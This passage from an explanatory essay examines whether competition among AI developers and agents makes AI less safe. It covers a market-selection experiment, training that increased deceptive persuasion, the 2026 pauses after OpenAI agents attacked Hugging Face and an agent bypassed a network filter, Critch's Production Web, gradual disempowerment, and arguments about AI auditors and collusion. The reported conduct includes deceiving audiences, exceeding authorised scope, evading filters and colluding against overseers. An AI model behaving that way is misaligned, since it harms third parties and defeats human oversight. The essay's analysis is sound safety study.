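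The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to copy, and they can choose obedience and docility. Farmers have ruthlessly selected cattle for thousands of years without breeding cattle that want to dominate them. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, so a system's success depends less on small inherited differences. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be a grave danger if they could reproduce without human supervision and compete to survive. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still thought this was a distant prospect.

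The comparison with breeding is good but not entirely reassuring. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. People who select for one trait can get a second one with it, especially if they don't look for the second.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to 20 agents, all running the same Claude model with slightly different written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. None of the agents knew the rules or received any feedback, so they couldn't scheme.

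In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator", since agents that showed their working had gone bankrupt. In a third group, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though the rise wasn't statistically significant. Selection, not the copying process, therefore caused the fall in the second market.

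A real customer would soon stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong 90% of the time. The experiment is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research or a summary of a long report. Hendrycks and his critics could both be right about different traits, with buyers selecting AI systems for the qualities they can see and competition on price and speed weakening the rest.

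### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models become less honest when trained on feedback from the audience they are trying to persuade. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

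For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who explained what they thought and picked a favourite. In one method, El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They then compared each trained model with the original on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

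The table shows the results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model 55% of the time.

| Task and harmful content | Qwen's gain | Qwen's messages with the problem | Llama's gain | Llama's messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
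| Elections: populism | 3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 points | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. Some of the invented details were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In a separate test, human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

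The paper's abstract makes the effect sound bigger than it was. The 188.6% rise it reports in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods.

It is less clear that deception won the audience over. With the first method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate barely changed. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the harm might come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's taste. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen versions would help separate the two.

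The simulated audience also judged the messages without seeing the facts behind them. Nobody could return a faulty product or stop trusting a seller who had lied. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents bidding against one another drifted towards deception when they could revise their own strategies, but acknowledges that its simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among agents bargaining in simulated deals. These studies show that models can learn to deceive when deception is rewarded, but not how often a real market would reward it.

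The competitors in El and Zou's experiment are sellers, candidates and people who want attention, not AI developers. Even if there were only one AI company, rival sellers would still want persuasive pitches. That company could refuse to train models this way without losing customers to a competitor, but it might prefer to sell such models. If there are many developers, one company's refusal is less effective because a seller can go to another developer or train an open-weight model, as El and Zou did.

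### Would customers and regulators reward reliable systems?

The usual reply is that dangerous products are bad for business. Businesses won't trust their accounts to an agent that deletes files or lies about its work, so a developer with a more reliable system should attract more customers. The alignment tax would then be partly an investment. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, other risky technologies that companies have developed in competitive markets. Airlines compete hard on price, but a crash can ruin an airline, and regulators can ground its planes.

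As El and Zou point out, US consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a company might be liable for the invented claim about silicone in these experiments. Online marketplaces can also set their own penalties. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that they lower the reputation of dishonest agents, which would give sellers a reason to avoid such agents even where no regulator monitors sales.

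This reply works well for failures that customers notice and suffer from themselves. It is much weaker for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something terrible, because customers would see only the good behaviour. It also doesn't help when the harm falls on somebody else, since a company may be happy with an agent that quietly breaks into a competitor's computers. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study crashes and fix their causes, but a sufficiently bad AI disaster might not leave that opportunity. Competition therefore probably makes AI systems more reliable in everyday use but gives developers little reason to spend money on preventing rare catastrophes.

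### What the leading developers did in 2026

The clearest evidence for a race to the bottom came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that version 3.0 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

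This closely resembles the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which every developer's capability is public and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, because the world might be no safer if it stopped while an equally capable and less careful rival carried on. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

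The events of the summer suggest the opposite. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

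OpenAI went further after an agent in training got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

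OpenAI gave up time and a product while Anthropic was close behind it, which a company in an all-out race wouldn't have done. Developers can evidently accept a substantial alignment tax without being forced to. But OpenAI acted only after its systems had escaped their limits, which suggests that it had spent too little on safety beforehand. An agent that attacks other companies is also a legal and commercial liability, so OpenAI had reasons to pause besides safety. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to visible failures, but weak evidence that they would make similar sacrifices to prevent hidden ones.

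They also don't show what OpenAI would have done without rivals. A lone developer might have stopped for six months instead of two weeks, or might have felt so secure that it never tested the model properly. Anthropic's policy change is more informative because it explicitly makes the company's caution depend on its competitors.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If every developer would like to be more careful but fears falling behind, an agreement could help them all. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His proposal has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI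 development* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised to match that commitment.

The order of the steps is what you'd expect from companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer gives up relatively little by letting evaluators in, even if nobody else does it. It could lose the lead by slowing down alone, so both companies made slowing down conditional on what others did. The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier, because a developer is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capability makes a race more dangerous, but credible information about safety could reassure a company that its rivals aren't cutting corners.

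On 29 September, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may help stop the worst practices, since a company that dismissed its auditor would attract attention. But a signatory that thought it was about to lose the race could still break its promises, and Chinese developers have made no such promises.

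Another reason to be suspicious of calls for pacing is that the leading companies could benefit commercially. If everyone slows down together, those companies keep their lead. A company with billions in revenue can also afford embedded evaluators and outside auditors more easily than a new company can. Rules that look like safety measures could therefore do more to keep competitors out than to improve safety.

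That suspicion is reasonable, but pacing could benefit Anthropic and OpenAI and still make AI safer for everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually makes a disaster less likely, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. If that is right, pacing might reduce risk partly by protecting the leading companies, though this would give a few companies more power. A proposal's details are a better guide than its author's motives. A rule that restrains only the most capable systems mainly burdens the leaders, while the burden of making every developer pay for the same audits falls mainly on everyone else.

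## Can AI systems that obey their owners still produce a result nobody wants?

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, all the owners might regret the result. Suppose ten fishing companies share a lake, and each has an AI system that faithfully manages its boats. An extra boat earns its company 10 units of money but lowers the value of future catches by 30 units, a loss the ten companies share equally. The company that sends the boat bears only 3 units of that loss, so it gains 7. If all ten send one, each company earns 10 units and loses 30, so every owner ends up 20 units worse off even though each system made the best choice for its owner.

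People fall into such traps without AI, and sometimes get out by agreeing on quotas. Researchers disagree about whether obedient AI systems would make the traps worse or help people escape them.

### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, who warned against rounding a system's alignment up to 1, imagines a trap that catches a whole economy. He tells several versions of this story, which he calls the Production Web.

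In the first version, researchers publish a new algorithm for language and planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. These analyse a firm's accounts, work and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also direct their staff and settle some personal conflicts. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it, and it replaces some chief executives.

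The most automated firms negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities join up with factories whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs no outside supplies. One firm develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these firms, who left with generous payoffs.

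At first, people benefit from this because goods become very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and governments lose the records auditors would have used. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawsuits fail because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who seem to be thriving. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

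Critch then changes who does what.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Managers | Software engineers | Managers |
| What the software learns next | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| Banks | Too slow, so firms stop using them | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the firms' business |
| Governments | Lose track of the firms | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and strict countries relax their rules or lose influence |
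| Ending | People die out | People die out | People die out |

In a fourth version, the whole change takes just over a year. Five software-run trading organisations appear by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They give people free houses, and they give some homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation.

Critch describes these stories as examples of a robust agent-agnostic process, a social process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. If a bank refuses to automate, firms find another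 way to pay each other, and if a country restricts them, they expand somewhere else.

Critch infers that fixing the agents one at a time may not be enough. A company whose AI gave up profit to protect farmland might lose its market to a company whose AI didn't. He therefore also wants to change how companies deal with one another, by reducing the pressure to produce and finding demonstrably more cooperative ways for them to interact. With the walkers, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person to leave the group. Critch doesn't think such changes replace work on individual systems, and he admits that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

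Critch counts the race to cut safety standards as another such process, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. Some of these processes are useful. He supports a proposal for regulators to compete to find the best ways of controlling AI risks. This competition could keep working even if any one regulator failed.

Critch's stories assume that a large part of the economy always adopts the fastest method available. One reader who admired the post found this too efficient, since large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against a company that replaces its staff. This objection makes the story slower and less certain but doesn't refute it. The web needs only enough automated firms to supply one another, and slow firms could survive alongside them for years without affecting what the automated firms do.

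### Would an aligned company stop serving its shareholders?

In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano asked where the money goes. A firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything, trade quickly and invest most of its earnings. Competition forces the firm to produce a lot, but it doesn't have to value production for its own sake, and its shareholders can still decide how to use the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano also wondered why an aligned chief executive wouldn't just tell the board that disaster was coming.

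Critch replied that the board would already have given up those conversations. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the board wants. Then the directors notice that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the AI to make decisions without consulting them. The AI may warn them that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to carry on. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards fail to arrange this, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on.

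Christiano replied that this chief executive is plainly misaligned, because it keeps the directors happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and gives them back only if you check every day. In his view, the Production Web is dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems in it are misaligned, so the obvious remedy is to build systems that benefit their shareholders.

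Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, also thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, which could arise with a single AI system, because the management assistants fail their own users. She added that if each system were aligned with its owner, the owners could ask the systems to work out how to cooperate. Even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to redesign itself to cooperate if it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same.

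Her last point seems right if the systems can check one another. An AI risks very little by cooperating only with rivals it has verified. If it has to trust them without checking, it could lose badly, and that risk might keep all the systems from cooperating.

Kosoy did see two reasons why a multipolar world might need extra technical work. One is the trap on the fishing lake. Systems that serve different users can reach an outcome that is worse for every user than another available outcome, and a different design might prevent this. The other is that aligned systems might have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, and would lose if safety measures made them less capable. Kosoy suspected that safety measures always reduce capability at least a little, and that aligned systems would therefore need a significant head start. A single dominant developer could guarantee that head start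 more easily than several companies that are weeks or months apart.

Another commenter imagined two systems that each put 90% weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources, and that compete so ruthlessly that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. They could avoid this outcome without either making a sacrifice, but they would need to trust each other. Suppose either system could ruin the Earth alone. If one is going to do so anyway, the other might as well grab what it can. But if one holds back, the other does best to hold back too, because it values a habitable Earth far more than the extra resources. The trap on the fishing lake is harder to escape because each system obeys only its own owner and so gains from sending the boat whatever the others do.

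### How much would it cost to look after people?

Christiano also doubted that companies could gain much by neglecting people. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99% of their income, and one person reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share would have fallen by about half. In the simplest model, where everyone earns the same return on their wealth, the share falls by only about a third. Either way, the person ends up thousands of times richer. If people need only a tiny part of a huge economy to live well, a company that supports them is at a negligible disadvantage.

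The estimate depends heavily on people saving almost everything. Christiano put today's global savings rate at about 25%. In the same simple model, a person who saved 25% while the average was 99% would end up ten times richer, but their share of the economy would fall by 99.9%. They could buy plenty of cheap goods but might be unable to outbid the automated firms for farmland or fresh water, whose supply wouldn't grow 10,000-fold with the economy. Critch's story ends with shortages of these resources.

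People could avoid this by saving more as they got richer, or by voting to tax the firms. Christiano pointed out that taxes already transfer far more from heavy savers to light ones than this competition would take away. Firms might move to low-tax countries, but he expected that to happen even more slowly. He seems right that the cost of supporting people is low, but whether anyone would pay it depends on who controls the money and the law when the shortages begin.

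Critch worried more about imitation than about savings. He described two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, businesses develop a culture focused only on power and efficiency, which makes the country more productive and more threatening. By the time the country's leaders see the problem, they can't suppress this culture, and the other country copies it to keep up. Critch feared that the production-minded parts of both countries would then cooperate so well that they would overwhelm everyone else.

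Christiano asked why the two business cultures would cooperate. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch suggested that two monopolies with fast automated negotiators might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but any two sensible firms might do that. Christiano's objection to the cooperation is stronger than Critch's reply. The copying in Critch's story is still plausible, because it is ordinary competition and doesn't require the two cultures to like each other.

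### Could governments step in?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the model of AI teams cutting corners in a race, thought governments would stop the Production Web if their AI advisers were honest. He noted that the US, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These few powers could regulate companies and force a slowdown, and they could accept a large loss of efficiency and still stay ahead of the rest of the world. An honest adviser would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought this would motivate them as the fear of nuclear war does, much more strongly than climate change.

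Critch gave at least a 10% chance to two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. Shulman thought that if each system were reasonably well aligned with its owner, most of the risk would disappear, including the risk from competition, because competition is the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned system a lot of freedom.

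Another commenter suggested that well-meaning leaders could delegate too much to AI. An AI that is excellent at logistics and planning might be poor at bargaining with a rival state, and its owner might not notice this weakness until a crisis. Shulman answered that a system powerful enough to be given so much authority ought to be good at forecasting such a disaster. That seems likely for a superintelligence but less so for the systems that come before it, which may be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another.

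Shulman acknowledged that his argument would weaken if AI allowed tiny firms and countries to match the great powers before those powers could stop them. The spread of capable open-weight models is therefore important, because a treaty between the United States and China is much easier to arrange than one that also has to bind every company with a data centre.

### Facts, and the word "aligned"

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Critch and Christiano agree that the AI chief executive follows the order to stop checking in and ends up far from what the directors want. Christiano calls it very misaligned. Critch would have said "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to adopt Christiano's word. The directors intend both to keep up with competitors this year and to stay in control of the company, and these intentions conflict. If alignment means doing what the owners intend, a system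 can be well aligned with the first intention while being badly misaligned with the second.

Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* against using the outcome of such cases to decide whether the AI was aligned. An intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If people choose among these meanings after something has gone wrong, they can describe almost any harm as unintended and blame misalignment. The claim that aligned systems don't cause disasters then becomes true by definition.

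Großmann's example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its users would have been delighted. If Transformers caused terrible harm decades later, it would be odd to conclude that the system had been misaligned. He proposes fixing the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time.

This test gives a mixed result for the Production Web. An AI chief executive that warns the board honestly and then follows its order looks aligned when the order is given. But if it later does nothing as the oxygen runs out because no board meeting has been scheduled, it is not following any instruction the directors could sensibly have meant. Critch's mechanism can therefore explain how well-aligned companies lose much of their human oversight. It can explain extinction only if the systems also become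 seriously misaligned along the way or their owners lose the power to act on good advice.

Even if everyone used the same words, they would still disagree about facts, such as how much work oversight takes. A commenter pointed out that if a small team could do a check-in in a couple of days, the AI chief executive would start out only slightly misaligned. But if each check-in took a significant part of the effort of training the system, the problem would look much more like Christiano's. A company's willingness to keep doing check-ins also depends on how much business it loses during each one.

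Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether companies will solve alignment without help. Critch expected trillion-dollar companies to keep trying to make their systems do what the companies want, so he thought an extra researcher would do more good by working on cooperation between companies and countries. Christiano thought many buyers would be content with systems that only appear to do a good job, so commercial pressure would not be enough to make systems safe. His view fits the evidence on competition better, since customers reward the qualities they can see. But it also weakens his claim that the Production Web is merely an alignment problem, because competition could keep that problem from being solved.

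By the end, Critch and Christiano were closer than their first comments suggested. Critch said the real failure would be "failing to cooperate on alignment", a task that requires skill at both cooperation and alignment, and Christiano thought they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about which kind of research does more good.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued more broadly that people could lose control without an AI takeover. They argued that institutions serve people partly because they need people to do the work. If AI does that work, institutions can succeed while serving people less and less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits them with introducing the term "gradual disempowerment", in contrast to the sudden loss of control in older accounts of AI catastrophe.

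In the economy, companies that don't need workers stop paying wages, which are most people's main source of income and bargaining power. Culture has a less obvious safeguard, which is that human societies have only been able to adopt ideas that leave their members alive and productive. A movement that told its followers to stop eating, for example, would die out. If AI systems produce most of the books, news and arguments, ideas could keep spreading even if they are terrible for people.

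The state depends on its citizens for work and taxes, so it has a practical reason to keep them reasonably satisfied. A government that got its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until human decisions came to seem slow or a security risk.

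Each loss can make the others worse. Citizens with no economic power find it harder to influence the government, and a government with powerful AI could shape culture in ways that make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be global and permanent. It could plausibly end in extinction, since people need a lot of resources to flourish. They argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

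In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic examines the same three areas and finds the economic argument unconvincing. The critic argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if they do, people can easily tax those wages at more than 50%. Human consumers with money would continue to shape culture, because AI systems would compete to produce what they want to read and watch. People who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

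The critic agrees that governments could neglect most citizens, but can't see how the leaders themselves would lose power. A few dozen people control the main countries and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would know if they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The critic guesses that a disaster in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

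This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose, but most people still could. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, as the critic accepts. If these owners' AI systems served them perfectly while everyone else lost their income and political influence, somebody would have wanted that outcome, or at least not minded it. It would still be a disaster for billions of people, and aligning the systems better with their owners would not prevent it.

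Defenders of the argument have two replies about the owners. First, it may be hard to buy a share of the whole economy. An index fund invests in publicly traded companies, so it wouldn't help if most of the growth happened in private ones. Second, one of the original paper's authors argues that companies and government departments develop and run most AI systems. A system could be perfectly aligned with a ministry whose aims had little to do with the interests of any minister or citizen.

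The second reply is more important because it challenges the idea that an owner is always a person with a survival instinct. A pension fund owns part of a company on behalf of people who may never learn what the company does. But institutions still act through people, and those people could ask an honest AI whether the institution was about to ruin them. The reply is strongest once those people have lost the authority to change course. One defender imagined an AI adviser that admits there is a problem but refuses to help anyone reform the government because the necessary steps would be illegal.

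Honest advice might also fail to prevent a result nobody wants. Another defender imagined an aligned system offering to build its owner a more powerful successor with a 90% chance of being aligned. A company with no competitors could decline and wait, but one that expected a rival to accept the same offer might take the gamble.

The critic also questions whether AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for as long as the scenario requires. During the years the disempowerment took, millions of superintelligent systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. Each generation would be better aligned than the last if the systems were honest and helpful enough to make progress. Systems bad enough to sabotage the work would instead pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover.

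But people would have to want the better systems, and the critic, in trying to strengthen the argument, explains why they might not. In the critic's scenario, there are about twenty frontier developers in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other companies adapt and sell their models. Some sell truthful AI, but most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. People come to think it is fine for an AI to spend some resources on goals of its own, because this belief justifies what they are already doing for profit. People who seek the truth invest their money and keep some control, but there are fewer of them each year.

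Having many developers does the most damage in this version. A single developer could decide to sell only truthful systems, though it could also sell only flattering ones. With twenty developers and hundreds of resellers, somebody will offer whatever customers want.

If every country required AI systems to be truthful, that option would disappear, so even in this version governments have a fairly simple way to intervene early.

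*Why do we need social singularity?* disputes a different assumption, that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, unrest, or the election of a government that restricts AI. People would have the most reason to resist while they still had votes and the economy still needed some of their labour. A slow disaster gives them more chances to resist than a fast one, if they recognise it before they lose the means to act.

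### What happens when agents work in groups?

Researchers can't fully test these stories, but they can test the narrower claim that agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. Großmann argues that a group of aligned systems can still cause harm, because alignment doesn't simply add up. He cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of several AI agents can achieve their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

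That result resembles the middle of Critch's Production Web story, where a company performs better as it drifts away from what its directors want. The result shows that better performance and worse alignment can go together, but not that the owners would fail to notice the drift or that competition would stop them from correcting it. Critch's story depends on both of those.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a case from outside the laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as outside its intended scope but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it".

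The agent's stated reason suggests that the group's behaviour mattered. But it might have attacked alone, since it also mentioned the impossible task, and a model's stated reasons aren't always the real ones. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same impossible task to an agent working alone, one whose peers refuse to attack, and one whose peers attack. These agents were breaking their developer's rules, so the incident is evidence that groups can make misalignment worse, rather than evidence that obedient systems can produce a bad result.

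Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market comes closer to that second problem. Accuracy collapsed even though no agent tried to cheat, but customers had no option to leave.

A shared-resource game like the fishing lake could test obedience more directly. Researchers would compare one AI system managing all ten fleets with ten copies of it, each serving a different company. The single manager should leave an extra boat in the harbour, because the boat earns 10 and costs 30. If it does, and the ten separate managers empty the lake, the cause is the conflict between their owners' interests, not a lack of skill. Researchers could then let the ten managers negotiate binding quotas. If the fish recovered, that would support Kosoy's view that aligned systems can design their own cooperation.

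Pricing games wouldn't test for a result nobody wants, because if two shops' AI agents learn to keep prices high, shoppers lose but both owners make more money. In the Production Web, the owners lose too. Even a well-designed lake experiment would leave out the hardest part of Critch's story, in which the owners keep handing over control because each expects the others to do it first. The experiment's managers would have fixed roles, and the owners could stop the game at any time.

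## Would rival AI systems check one another, fight or combine?

Most of the AI systems in the last section's stories did roughly what their owners told them. If some systems have goals of their own, people's safety also depends on how those systems treat one another. People could set one system to watch another, but the systems might gain more by colluding, which means cooperating against the interests of the people they work for. They might also fight one another and harm people in the process.

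### Setting AI systems to watch one another

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, describes "AI checks and balances" as one of his main hopes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes. He compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell which candidates are honest, but if the candidates criticise one another, the child may have to check only a few simple facts.

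His simplest example is computer security. An AI system with its own goals might find a flaw in a bank's software and keep it secret until the flaw becomes useful. Developers could therefore train separate systems that are rewarded only for finding and fixing flaws, so they gain nothing by hiding one. Hiding a flaw is even less attractive if several such systems compete. If four others each have a 50% chance of finding the same flaw, the chance that all four miss it is only 6%, or somewhat more if they share blind spots, as similarly trained models tend to.

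Security flaws suit this approach because a person can test whether a reported flaw is real. Motives are much harder to check. If one AI claims that another's business plan is a disguised grab for power, and the other denies it, the person in charge may not know which to believe. Karnofsky admits that such debates could quickly become too difficult for people to judge. Rewarding auditors for convincing accusations also gives them a reason to make false ones.

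He also worries that auditors might serve their own goals best by keeping quiet about the most serious problems. He suggests making this less likely by using a varied group of auditors, including some with limited abilities. A powerful system planning a deception would then have to fool all of them as well as the people in charge. This would help if the weaker auditors noticed different things, but not if the powerful system could fool them all in the same way.

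The engineer Eric Drexler proposes preventing collusion through the way people organise AI systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services with separate, limited tasks. A system that designs a chip doesn't need to know which system will check the design, or to remember the last chip it worked on. *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) argues that even extremely capable systems needn't collude. Colluders need a common aim, a way to coordinate and some confidence that nobody will expose them. Developers can make all three harder to get by using differently trained systems, limiting what each one knows and minimising contact between them.

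A company that follows Drexler's advice has less useful agents, because they forget every job and can't talk to one another. This loss of usefulness is an alignment tax. Competitors that let their agents share files and messages will probably get more work out of them.

### The case that rivals would combine

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AI systems off against one another stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He thought a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act like a single agent. He would expect twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humans, who couldn't take part because they couldn't reason reliably about the systems' code.

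Thane Ruthenis develops this argument in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. He assumes that the systems care about neither people nor one another. They could cooperate by building a joint successor whose goals are a weighted average of theirs. If one AI's goal were to cover planets with factories and an equally powerful rival's goal were to cover them with telescopes, the successor could give half the planets to each. People couldn't safely join the deal because they couldn't check what the successor would do, and if they could, they would already have built an aligned AI.

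Ruthenis also describes a kind of cooperation that needs no contact. He expects AI systems to converge on similar methods of reasoning as they improve, because some methods are better than others. Each system could then predict the others by looking at its own reasoning. He compares them to two criminals whom the police question separately, and who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi. A third man, whom neither knows well, tells a different story and looks like a liar. An AI that thought about betraying the others would realise that they were all having the same thought, and that they would all do worse if they acted on it.

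Ruthenis thinks people can reject both of these ideas and still expect an alliance. Powerful groups that hate one another often exploit weaker groups together, he argues, because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and more often. In his example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other by making one of them a sensible offer. Before the tribe's next meeting, the two powers have talked many times, the offer has leaked, and the other power has made a better one.

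In real history, weaker states have sometimes survived between rival powers. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies in the nineteenth century, partly because both empires found a buffer state useful. It still had to give up a lot of territory. But Siam's rulers understood European politics fairly well. The gap between people and superintelligent systems could be far larger than the gap between Siam and the empires, and the systems might have no use for a buffer.

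### What a plot would need

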